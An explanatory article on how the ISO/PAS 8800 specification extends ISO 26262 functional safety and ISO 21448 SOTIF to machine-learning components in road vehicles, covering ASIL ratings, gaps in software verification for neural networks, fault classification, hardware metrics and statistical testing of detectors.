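# How ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (SOTIF) to machine learning

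## The two older standards and the specification built on them

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800:2024) is a specification for companies that build artificial intelligence into vehicle functions that affect safety. Its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a federation of national standards bodies. ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The specification deals mainly with machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from training on example data, not from rules that a programmer writes. A typical case is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images.

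ISO/PAS 8800 tailors and extends two older standards, and much of it is hard to follow without knowing them. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken.

### ISO 26262: hazards from faults

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, was published in November 2011. It adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, to road vehicles. The first edition applied to passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms. The second edition, published in December 2018, covers all series-production road vehicles except mopeds. The standard deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems.

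Malfunctioning behaviour is a failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. The standard separates three steps that lead to it. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make an element fail, such as a cracked solder joint in a wheel-speed sensor. An error is a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one, such as the sensor reading zero at motorway speed. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour. For example, the anti-lock system reacts as if the wheel had locked and releases its brake.

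ISO 26262 addresses two kinds of fault. Engineers cannot predict an individual random hardware fault, such as a flipped memory bit, but they can estimate how often such faults occur. They add self-tests and redundant parts, then calculate whether the remaining failure rate is low enough. A systematic fault, such as a programming error, has a definite cause in design or production, and only a change to the design or the process removes it. A second identical computer gives no protection against a programming error because it runs the same software. The standard therefore guards against systematic faults mostly by requiring discipline in how people specify, design, review and test.

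That discipline follows a V-shaped process. Engineers start at the top left with a vehicle function and its hazards. They work down the left arm by breaking the vehicle's requirements into more detailed ones for the system, then for its hardware and software. At the bottom they build the circuits and write the code. They work up the right arm by testing small units, then the integrated hardware and software, and finally the system in the vehicle. Each test checks the product against the specification at the same level on the left.

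The parts of ISO 26262 are numbered to follow the development process. Part 3 covers the concept phase, including hazard analysis. Part 4 covers system-level development, Part 5 hardware and Part 6 software. Part 8 covers the supporting processes that run alongside these phases, including configuration management, change management and the qualification of software tools. This approach depends on written requirements precise enough to test against, a condition that trained models meet poorly.

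The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) determines how strict the process must be. Engineers determine the ASIL during hazard analysis and risk assessment, before detailed design. They rate each hazardous event, meaning a hazard in a particular driving situation, on three scales.

| Class | Severity of injury (S) | Exposure to the situation (E) | Controllability by the driver (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
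| 0 | None | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate | Very low probability | Simple |
| 2 | Severe, survival probable | Low probability | Normal: most drivers could act in time |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible |
| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Loss of braking on all wheels, for example, can be fatal (S3), drivers need their brakes under most operating conditions (E4), and few could avoid a crash without them (C3). A table in ISO 26262 assigns this combination ASIL D, the highest level. If none of the classes is zero, adding their numbers gives the same result as the table: 10 points yield ASIL D, 9 ASIL C, 8 ASIL B and 7 ASIL A. A lower sum yields QM, for "quality management", which means that a company's ordinary quality processes suffice. A hazard that is just as deadly and uncontrollable but possible only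 in very rare conditions (S3, E1, C3) is therefore rated ASIL A.

Engineers assume that the malfunction has occurred and use the three scales to rate what would follow from it, not how likely the component is to fail. The ratings are qualitative, and two manufacturers can reach different levels for similar functions. Engineers assign the hazardous event's ASIL to a safety goal and to every requirement they derive from that goal. Designers can lower the level for a single component by decomposition, which splits a requirement between redundant and sufficiently independent components. For example, two components at ASIL A can together satisfy a requirement at ASIL B.

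The ASIL depends on the possible harm, whatever technology the component uses. An ASIL D requirement is therefore no less strict for a neural network.

ISO 26262 also deliberately leaves out nominal performance, which is how well an electronic system does its job when it works as designed. The first edition excluded it from the standard's scope (ISO, 2011). According to *Driving safety forward*, a publication of the British standards body BSI, this exclusion assumes that nominal performance is already acceptably safe. That is a fair assumption for an airbag controller, because engineers know well what it has to do and how to test it. The assumption is much less reasonable for a system that has to interpret a street from camera images.

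### ISO 21448: hazards without faults

ISO 21448 addresses the excluded part, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency is a gap in the specification, or a limit in what the technology can do (a performance insufficiency), that can lead to hazardous behaviour without any fault. The standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers specification gaps both at vehicle level and in the vehicle's electronic elements. An emergency brake has such a gap if nobody specified that it must react to a person pushing a bicycle. It has a performance insufficiency if the requirement exists but the camera cannot resolve the person at the necessary distance. An example of misuse is a driver falling asleep because the lane-keeping assistant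 seems to cope.

Two cases show the boundary between the two standards. In the first, the power supply of a forward-facing camera fails and the image freezes, so the car does not detect a pedestrian who steps into the road. ISO 26262 applies because a hardware fault caused the malfunction. Engineers must design the system to detect the frozen image within a fraction of a second and then warn the driver or fall back on another sensor.

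In the other case, every part works as built, but glare from the low sun washes out part of the image and the detection software misses a pedestrian. A self-test finds no fault, and replacing the camera with an identical one does not help. ISO 21448 covers this case. The functional insufficiency is the limited ability of the camera and software to cope with strong light. The glare is the triggering condition, a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Possible remedies are a better image sensor, a radar that glare does not affect, or a rule that switches the function off when the sun is low.

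The difficulty with triggering conditions is that nobody can list them all. ISO 21448 handles this by sorting driving scenarios into four areas:

- Area 1: known and not hazardous
- Area 2: known and hazardous
- Area 3: unknown and hazardous
- Area 4: unknown and not hazardous

Developers shrink Areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose test drivers discover that reflections on a wet road confuse the detector. The scenario was already hazardous, but now it is known, so it moves from Area 3 to Area 2. When the developers add a radar and show by targeted tests that the car now brakes, the scenario moves to Area 1. Targeted tests can deal with Area 2, but Area 3 requires methods that can reveal hazards the developers did not anticipate, such as long drives in real traffic or many randomly varied simulations.

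Some of Area 3 always remains, so developers have to decide how much risk is tolerable. ISO 21448 calls for acceptance criteria, which define the level below which risk is no longer considered unreasonable. A criterion may be a number, for example a maximum rate of a certain hazardous event, and developers may base it on accident statistics or the performance of careful human drivers. They then translate it into a validation target, such as a number of test hours.

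A simple statistical model gives the amount of testing needed to demonstrate such a target. If hazardous events occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, this probability must be at most 5%, which requires T to be about 3/λ. A criterion of one event per million hours therefore requires about three million test hours without an event. This result holds only if the test hours resemble real use and the system stays the same throughout. Developers therefore also rely on simulation and on arguments about individual causes.

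ISO 21448 covers vehicle functions that need an accurate picture of the situation around the vehicle, which sensors and algorithms supply. The main examples are emergency braking and automated driving. The standard excludes existing systems with well-established and trusted verification methods, such as stability control and airbags.

### ISO/PAS 8800: scope and division of labour

PAS stands for "publicly available specification", one of ISO's quicker document types. A committee can use it when an industry needs guidance before the experts are ready for a full International Standard. The committee gathers feedback from users, and within a few years ISO either develops the specification into a standard or withdraws it. ISO 21448 also began as a PAS, which ISO published under the same title in January 2019 and withdrew on 30 June 2022, the day the full standard came out. Although ISO/PAS 8800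 is publicly available, it is not free; ISO sells the 172-page document for 227 Swiss francs.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, again excluding mopeds. It addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI elements. An AI element is an AI system or any part of it, including the trained model. An output insufficiency is a functional insufficiency that appears at an element's output, such as a missed stop sign.

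ISO/PAS 8800 covers the interaction between a car and a roadside unit that detects objects and sends it the results, but not the development of the unit itself. The specification gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI methods. Although it concentrates on machine learning, it does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors or extends clauses of ISO 26262 to address risks from malfunctioning behaviour of an AI system. For risks from functional insufficiencies, it extends the concepts of ISO 21448 and adds a causal model of where insufficiencies in an AI system come from. Developers use that model to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk.

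The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 does not exactly match that of the older standards. It covers an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which ISO 21448 does not. ISO/PAS 8800 therefore applies SOTIF concepts to some functions outside the scope of ISO 21448. Some AI technology is also simple enough that ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for it.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis or risk analysis, which remain vehicle-level tasks under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving. A team developing a pedestrian detector, for example, receives safety requirements from the encompassing system (the larger vehicle system that contains the AI system) and has to show that the AI system meets them. The team does not decide how dangerous a missed pedestrian is. ISO/PAS 8800 is not designed to catch anything the vehicle-level hazard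 analysis has overlooked.

The specification also sets no general threshold for how good an AI system must be. ISO says the applications are too varied, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must instead build an assurance argument, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Separate clauses cover the derivation of safety requirements, architecture, data, testing, safety analysis, operation in the field and confidence in development tools. Setting no general threshold seems sensible for a first edition, but it demands a lot of whoever judges the argument, since two companies could follow the same clauses and produce very different evidence.

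### History and the planned ISO 8800

ISO originally proposed ISO/PAS 8800 to close any gaps in ISO 26262 concerning AI components and supporting processes such as tool qualification, and to harmonise the existing material on AI in annexes of ISO 21448 and a technical report on automated driving. ISO presented the plan in September 2021 (ISO, 2021) to GRVA, the United Nations working party that prepares regulations on automated and connected vehicles, and GRVA asked to hear more at a later session. ISO published the specification on 13 December 2024.

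ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. The specification remains valid in the meantime. ISO apparently first planned to split it into two new specifications, one for definitions and concepts and one for general requirements, and listed both as new proposals that same day (ISO, 2026). It has since abandoned both projects, the second on 16 March. By then, it had already received a proposal for a full International Standard numbered 8800.

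That standard is now being developed as a series. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts in its work programme, a stage that comes before any committee draft. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* is to define the vocabulary and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* is to set general requirements and a safety lifecycle that apply to any AI technology, and later parts can refine these for particular methods such as machine learning. The scope of the 2024 text lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but the scope of the new series refers only to "AI errors", so it is unclear whether the division between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 will survive in its present form.

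ISO has announced no publication date. *AI-Enabled Road Vehicles*, an undated paper from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), refers to "ISO 8800 (2029)" and proposes it as a common framework to connect general AI standards with the needs of the car industry. In June 2026, the working group behind ISO/PAS 8800 began two companion reports, one on applying the specification to automotive use cases and one titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. ISO has listed ISO 21448 as due for revision since October 2025, so the new series will have to fit a SOTIF standard that is changing at the same time.

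## Where the older standards fell short for machine learning

Part 6 of ISO 26262 applies the V-shaped process to software. Engineers refine safety requirements into an architecture, then unit designs and finally code, checking each step against the one before. This process only works if people can state completely what the software must do, read its code, trace that code back to the requirements and test it thoroughly. These conditions are reasonable for a hand-written braking program, but a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images meets hardly any of them.

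### Part 6 applied to a pedestrian detector

Nobody has a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) considers the rule that a standing object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian. An object that fits this rule is nearly always a pedestrian, but the rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair. It also depends on recognising a leg in an array of pixels, which is as hard to specify as recognising a pedestrian.

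Developers train an image detector on labelled examples. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, argued that a training set cannot replace the specification called for in Part 6. The set covers only the situations shown in its images, and safety-critical ones are often rare among them. Training does not count as verification either, because a detector that reproduces the labels of its training images shows only that the training worked.

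Reading the code that runs a trained network does not help much, because it is short and generic. It multiplies its input by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the outcome to the next layer. With other weights, much the same code could find traffic signs. Reading the millions of weights tells a reviewer almost nothing about how the detector reacts to a child in a dark coat. In hand-written software a reviewer can point to the lines that implement a requirement, but no identifiable group of weights implements "detect wheelchair users". *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, traces this difference to the role of data, which determine what a machine-learning component does, as instructions do in a classical program. Retraining can also produce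 very different weights, even from the same data, so developers cannot easily reuse an earlier safety assessment.

Part 6 also calls for measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of program statements that run during testing, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur. A stricter metric, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. In a hand-written program, low coverage means that some behaviour is untested. But a neural network runs nearly the same code for every image. Often the only decision it makes frequently is whether a neuron's value is above zero, and a single image produces both outcomes many thousands of times. One test image can therefore bring all three metrics close to 100% while showing only how the detector handles that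 image.

Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, consider such metrics inadequate for judging robustness. Artificial test images can activate more neurons without resembling the unfamiliar images a car's camera will capture on the road.

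Test failures are another problem. Programmers can correct every software error they know about, and Salay and Czarnecki conclude that under Part 6 of ISO 26262 each failure on the test set is serious, whatever the ASIL. Yet a trained detector usually gets some test images wrong, and retraining that fixes some of these errors may introduce others. The standard does accept a very low rate of random hardware faults, but the detector's error rate can't be treated the same way because its errors are not random in that sense. The detector may miss the same cyclist in the same light every time, so it could make far more errors than the average suggests in a car that drives a dark road each evening.

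### Early assessments of the software methods

Salay and colleagues checked each method in Part 6 to see how many remain usable despite these problems. They counted 75 methods, 34 of which apply to individual software units. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only inside such units and connect the units with hand-written software.

Some of the 34 unit-level methods work unchanged. Tests at the boundaries of the permitted input, for example, need only inputs and outputs. Fault injection also works, since testers can break connections in a network or alter its weights at random. Other methods need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through an implementation step by step. About 40% of the methods, or roughly 14, make no sense for a network. For example, Part 6 discourages programmers from using one variable name for several purposes, which has no equivalent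 in a trained model. The highly recommended methods that work unchanged are mostly for the lower ASILs, which is discouraging for a function with a higher ASIL, such as emergency braking.

The 2018 report counts 83 methods, apparently because it adds eight coding guidelines. In it, Salay and Czarnecki estimated separately what developers lose without a specification and what they lose without an implementation that people can interpret. For each ASIL *a* they calculated the score

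S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

where the sums run over all methods *m* of one type. R is 1 if the standard recommends the method at that ASIL and 2 if it highly recommends it. C is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. The averages over the four ASILs were as follows.

| Situation | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
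| A specification, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means checking a design or implementation by means such as inspection and formal analysis. It is weakened most when people cannot interpret the network, while testing is weakened mainly by the missing specification. A camera-based pedestrian detector usually has both problems. The report gives no score for that case, but a method that works with neither an interpretable network nor a specification should also work when only one is missing, so the scores should be no higher than 26% and 52%.

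These percentages measure only applicability. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) point out in *Organization of machine learning based product development* that the assessment does not cover how well the applicable methods catch failures peculiar to machine learning. Both assessments also used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, and the second edition appeared four months after the 2018 report, so the counts are best taken as a rough indication of the gap.

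Salay and Czarnecki proposed twelve new requirements for Part 6 and rewrote three existing ones. The first new requirement allows developers to use machine learning only where ordinary programming cannot acceptably do the job. Detecting obstacles within 10 metres would not qualify, because engineers can specify the task precisely and program it with radar or lidar (laser ranging). Detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres would qualify, but if the car only has to avoid collisions, the obstacle detector may be enough, since pedestrians are obstacles too.

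Where machine learning is necessary, developers would write the strongest partial specification they can. For a detector F and an image I, it might include these two conditions:

- If F(I) = yes, the object is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall.
- F(g(I)) = F(I), where g shifts the content of the image one pixel to the right.

Neither condition defines a pedestrian, but both apply to an unlimited number of images, more than any training set can cover. Developers can use these conditions to select data, train and check the network, and reject implausible outputs while the car is driving. They would also have to specify the training and test data, with better coverage of riskier situations. Other proposals call for the most interpretable type of model that can perform the task and for an analysis of why each test passed or failed, since a detector may pass by recognising the pavement beneath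 pedestrians.

The 2017 paper contains two broader recommendations. The first is to state requirements by their purpose, for example by requiring accepted ways to make an implementation clearer instead of rules about variable names. The second is that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Such a network has no stable division into components that an assessor could examine separately.

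### The committee's own gap analysis

ISO's own comparison is Annex C of ISO/PAS 8800, a seven-page "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML". In the August 2024 draft, it has one section on Part 4 (system-level development) and one on Part 6 (software development). The Part 4 section is only about a page long, so the committee apparently thought, as Salay and colleagues had, that software development needed the most tailoring. Salay and colleagues had also found problems in the hazard analysis of Part 3, but ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level. The annex is informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

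*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a shift in safety focus from the implementation to data and tooling, but criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for presupposing numerical targets that may not exist.

### ISO 21448: the right kind of hazard, but little on the model

ISO 21448 fits the pedestrian detector better in one respect, because engineers can treat a missed pedestrian as a functional insufficiency without having to find a fault in the code.

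ISO 21448 also deals with machine learning explicitly. Its forerunner had a two-page annex called "Implications for off-line training", meaning training that ends before the system goes into use (ISO, 2019). The full standard has Annex D.2, listed in Simkin's *AI and Functional Safety* (2023) as "Implications for Machine Learning". The contents list from ISO (2022) marks all of Annex D as informative, so a company can conform to ISO 21448 without following its advice on machine learning. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), neither older standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, which most camera-based detectors use.

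The main gap is between safety work on the vehicle and development of the model. Salay and Czarnecki noticed it while the forerunner of ISO 21448 was still in preparation. That document covered performance limits in the hazard analysis, the safety concept and vehicle-level tests, but had no counterpart to the software development requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. If a detector overlooks people under umbrellas, for example, engineers can use the SOTIF process to identify umbrellas as a triggering condition and decide to add a radar. The team that trains the network needs more detailed guidance, such as how many images of people under umbrellas to use, how often the network may miss such a person, and what would prove that retraining has solved the problem.

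According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 harmonises and extends the concepts in Annex D.2, with specific guidance on defining safety requirements for machine learning, analysing its safety, and creating the supporting evidence during development and deployment. In the umbrella example, a safety requirement could limit the percentage of people under umbrellas that the network fails to detect. The safety analysis would look for the cause of those failures, perhaps a shortage of rainy scenes in the training data, and the evidence could include results on images that the team had kept out of training.

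An experiment by Henriksson and colleagues shows why evidence about the particular model matters. They argue that the SOTIF process should lead to a requirement for a supervisor, a program that rejects images too unlike the training data. They tested three supervisors on four networks trained on the same small photographs. On a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing gives 50, one supervisor, ODIN, scored 99.8 at separating random noise from ordinary photographs with one network and 5.5 with another. They had not tuned the supervisors for each network, so better results may be possible. Still, a developer could correctly conclude that a car needs a supervisor and then install one that fails with the chosen network.

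ISO 21448 is also limited in scope, and better guidance on models would not change that. The standard does not cover an engine control unit optimised by AI, because the unit does not need to perceive the road. Yet such a controller could be unsafe even when no part has failed, for instance by commanding too much torque at a combination of temperature and altitude that was missing from its training data.

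*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) examines an AI model that estimates how much charge an electric car's battery holds. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. The paper uses ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 together and considers ISO 21448 unnecessary because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras. Even so, the model's training data may no longer represent the conditions the battery meets in use, which is a typical concern with machine learning.

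### What still applies

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) calls the two older standards "no longer sufficient" for the risks of AI. That is a fair summary of the criticism, but the standards are still needed. A neural network runs on ordinary chips and exchanges data with ordinary software, and both can fail as they would in any other system. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates the specification's requirement that developers still fulfil ISO 26262 for random hardware faults and classic systematic faults.

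Many safety techniques also work without knowledge of the network's internal workings. Salay and colleagues found that machine learning introduces new faults, such as errors in the training set, but that these lead to a familiar type of failure, a wrong output for some input. Engineers can therefore protect against such failures with existing techniques. Skoglund and colleagues add a simple conventional monitor to their battery estimator, which engineers can develop with established methods. The monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block a dangerous output. The AI model must still meet some safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every kind of failure.

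Radlak and colleagues, who work partly at the safety company exida, argued against a separate standard for machine learning because writing one would take a long time and could duplicate or contradict existing standards. ISO 26262 already leaves much open; for example, it calls for fault injection tests without defining them in detail. They proposed adding the new material, such as dataset requirements, to the documents that ISO 26262 already requires, starting with the concept phase in Part 3. Their case for continuity is strong, particularly for suppliers with established processes. But adding dataset requirements to existing documents does not settle what those requirements should be, and Radlak and colleagues expected detailed guidance to come from elsewhere.

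Some AI technology may not need even that guidance. ISO's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers functional safety and AI across industries and sorts AI technology into classes by the complexity of the problem and how well adequate safety can be shown using existing standards. Class I corresponds to the AI technology for which ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 gives no example, but a small decision tree seems a plausible candidate because people can read its rules, and Salay and Czarnecki found that branch coverage and MC/DC apply to it directly.

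## How AI elements and their faults are fitted into ISO 26262

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves most of the hardware and software around a trained network under ISO 26262. A team using both documents first has to decide which document covers each part of its product, and then which covers each type of error.

### Where the parts of a detector belong

ISO 26262 divides a vehicle's electronics into levels. The top level is the item, which implements a function of the vehicle, such as emergency braking. The levels below it are systems, then hardware and software components. The lowest software level is the unit, the smallest component that engineers can test on its own. ISO/IEC 22989, a general AI standard, sets out the vocabulary that AI specialists use. Clause 6.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 maps the levels in ISO 26262 and ISO/IEC 22989 to its own, which include the AI system, the AI component and the AI model.

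An AI system can sit at different levels of the ISO 26262 hierarchy. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) quotes the ISO/PAS 8800 definition, "item or element that utilises one or more AI models", and an element can be anything from a system to a single software unit. A sign detector, for example, is an AI system at a lower level of the hierarchy. With end-to-end learning, from camera image to steering command, nearly the whole item could be an AI system.

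Skoglund and colleagues put the AI system as a whole and the AI models under ISO/PAS 8800. The full item, all non-AI elements and any AI components that are not models stay under ISO 26262. The term "AI component" is misleading because it can refer to ordinary code inside an AI system. The parts of a camera-based stop sign detector would be divided roughly as follows.

| Part of the detector | Level in ISO 26262 | Role in the AI system | Main document |
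|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing code, which resizes images and rejects unusable ones | Software component | AI component without a model | ISO 26262 |
| Trained network with its weights | Software component or unit (disputable) | AI model | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Post-processing code, which removes duplicate detections | Software component | AI component without a model | ISO 26262 |
| Runtime library, which carries out the network's calculations | Software component | Part of the execution platform | ISO 26262 |
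| Accelerator chip | Hardware component | Part of the execution platform | ISO 26262 |

The last column gives only the main document. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson) notes that elements containing a model are assumed to be subject to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as well. The boundary between documents can also fall within a single component. For example, post-processing code usually discards detections below a confidence threshold that developers choose from data. The code that applies the threshold is ordinary software, but a threshold chosen from unrepresentative images is not a coding error.

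The AI system's safety requirements come from the existing ISO 26262 process, as shown in the part of an ISO/PAS 8800 table that Mickle and Nelson reproduce. The item definition in Part 3 helps specify the input space, which is the range of inputs for which the AI system must work. The functional and technical safety concepts in Parts 3 and 4 can supply the requirements for the AI system. Where relevant, the team also records the ASIL capability of the inputs, because a detector cannot be more dependable than the camera signal it receives.

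### What counts as a software unit

Annex F of ISO/PAS 8800, which is three pages long and not binding, covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks. The choice of unit has large consequences because Part 6 of ISO 26262 sets detailed requirements for designing and verifying each unit.

One option is to treat the whole network as a unit, which brings back the problems with inspection and code coverage. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) concludes that some requirements cannot apply to such a unit, and compares this with the partial exclusion that ISO 26262 already makes for model-based development.

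A much smaller candidate is a single mathematical operation, such as a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image. This suits Part 6 well because every input has one correct result. Engineers can therefore write a normal unit test for the convolution, but a correct convolution is no evidence that the network finds stop signs.

Engineers can run a group of layers from a neural network separately, but nobody has specified what the group should output, so testers have nothing to compare its output with. *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (O'Brien, 2025) lists unit tests, module tests and tests at internal interfaces among the techniques that do not directly apply to typical AI models.

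Using two kinds of unit would probably work best. The operations in the runtime library can be units under Part 6, while the trained network is tested as a whole against its AI safety requirements. This fits the rule, restated by Hawkins, that developers must test the integrated AI system as well as any AI components that can be tested alone.

### Three reasons for a missed stop sign

Suppose a car's detector misses a stop sign in heavy rain. One possible cause is a random hardware fault, such as a flipped bit in a stored weight. Another is a systematic fault in the inference code, the software that runs the trained network. For example, a bug might swap the image's red and blue channels. ISO 26262 covers both kinds of fault.

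A model can also make an error because its training data contained hardly any heavy rain. The chip and the code then work as designed, and the error is a functional insufficiency of the model, which ISO/PAS 8800 handles by extending ISO 21448. Hawkins describes a sign detector trained on about 52,000 images from German roads. The developers found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones.

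Engineers can often separate these causes by replaying the recorded image on a trusted reference computer with the original weights. If the reference also misses the sign, the model is the likely cause. If the reference detects the sign, the fault is in the car's software or hardware. A software bug should appear in every car with the same software, whereas a flipped bit should affect only one.

The terminology makes faults needlessly hard to classify. Mickle and Nelson describe a model's functional insufficiency as a "systematic" safety-related error, which is true in the sense that the mistakes are repeatable. Because "systematic" can cover these errors too, the requirement restated by Hawkins presumably had to specify that only "classic" systematic faults fall under ISO 26262.

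Compression is harder to classify. Developers often convert weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers so that the network runs faster on the car's chip. If the weights range from −1 to 1 and the integers from −127 to 127, one step is about 0.008, and a weight of 0.003 is rounded to zero. Thousands of such changes can make the network somewhat less accurate. Nothing has malfunctioned, so the loss is best treated as a functional insufficiency caused by a design decision. Mickle and Nelson give the optimisation of model parameters as an example of such a cause. But if the conversion program uses the wrong scale for one layer, the cause is a bug in a tool, even though the symptom in the car may be identical.

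In either case, it helps that ISO/PAS 8800, according to Hawkins, requires developers to identify the differences between the development environment and the target execution environment (the hardware and software in the car), and to evaluate how these differences could affect the safety requirements. In practice, this means repeating the important tests with the compressed network on the actual chip.

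A defective labelling tool can involve both a systematic fault and a functional insufficiency. If the tool silently deletes the labels of partly hidden signs, it has a systematic fault, but the tool itself is not installed in the vehicle. The network learns correctly from the incorrect labels, so the vehicle receives a network with a functional insufficiency. The team must repair the tool, correct the labels and retrain the network.

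### Hardware metrics and flipped bits

The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 listed Parts 4, 6 and 8 of ISO 26262 as the parts it tailors or extends, but not Part 5, which covers hardware. The published introduction refers only to "relevant clauses", but the hardware targets appear to be unchanged. Ramesh's *Overview of Emerging Safety Standards*, written at General Motors during the drafting, likewise describes hardware and software items as following the existing standards.

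For ASIL D, Part 5 uses three targets:

- The single-point fault metric must be at least 99%. At most 1% of the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware may come from faults that can violate a safety goal directly because no safety mechanism catches them.
- The latent-fault metric must be at least 90%. Of the remaining failure rate, at most 10% may come from faults that stay hidden and become dangerous in combination with another fault.
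- The rate of random hardware failures that violate the safety goal must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or ten per billion hours.

If an accelerator chip with 500 failures per billion hours had to meet the first target by itself, at most five of those failures could fall under the 1% allowance. Those five would use up half of the overall limit, which the chip shares with the camera, the power supply and the brakes.

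How dangerous a flipped bit is depends on its position and the number format. If a weight of 0.5 is stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its lowest bit changes it by about 0.00000006, which will almost never matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can ruin the whole calculation. In the 8-bit format described above, the worst flip changes the weight by only about 1. Compression can therefore limit the damage from hardware faults, even though it can also reduce accuracy.

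Fault injection can measure what share of bit flips are dangerous. Engineers flip one bit at a time, run a set of test images and compare the detections with those of the undamaged network. If the memory has 200 flips per billion hours and 2% of the injected flips cause missed signs, the rate of dangerous flips is four per billion hours. This estimate depends on the choice of images. A flip that makes no difference in clear daylight may cause the network to miss a faint sign in the rain, so gaps in the test data can make the hardware look safer than it is. A team can avoid the problem by counting every flip as dangerous and using memory that corrects single-bit errors.

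### Test cases need statistics

O'Brien describes a consensus among safety engineers that hardware needs quantitative analysis and software needs qualitative analysis. A trained network does not fit this division because it is software, but developers need statistics to show how often it is wrong.

ISO/PAS 8800 keeps the methods in ISO 26262 Part 6 for deriving test cases. Hawkins lists these as requirements analysis, equivalence classes, boundary values and error guessing. In ordinary software, an equivalence class is a group of inputs that the program should treat alike, so testing a few representatives is enough. That assumption is unsafe for a neural network, which may detect one traffic sign in light fog and miss the next, so each class needs a larger sample of images.

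The number of classes also grows quickly. Hawkins's example varies rain, fog and glare in four steps each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign in three steps each. That gives up to 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations, though some may be impossible in practice. With 100 images for each, the team would need 172,800 images, more than three times as many as it collected. Error guessing can help set priorities. In the example, domain experts suggested conditions that are difficult for human drivers, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light.

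Every test case still needs a pass criterion. According to O'Brien, a note in clause 12.3.3 states that for machine learning the analysis of requirements relies on statistical tests. One of Hawkins's requirements is that the detector find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. If frames were independent, 59 successes in a row would demonstrate this with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. However, a detector with a true success rate of 97% would pass this test only about one time in six, so a practical test needs a larger sample and must allow some misses. Successive video frames of the same sign are far from independent, so the required sample is larger still.

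A measured error rate applies only to a particular mix of conditions. O'Brien gives the failure rate in an operating domain O as

λ_O = Σ λ(x) · p_O(x),

where λ(x) is the failure rate in context x and p_O(x) is how likely that context is. If a detector misses 1% of signs in dry weather and 10% in heavy rain, its overall miss rate is 1.2% where heavy rain makes up 2% of driving, but 2.8% where it makes up 20%. The same model can therefore meet its target in one country and fail in another.

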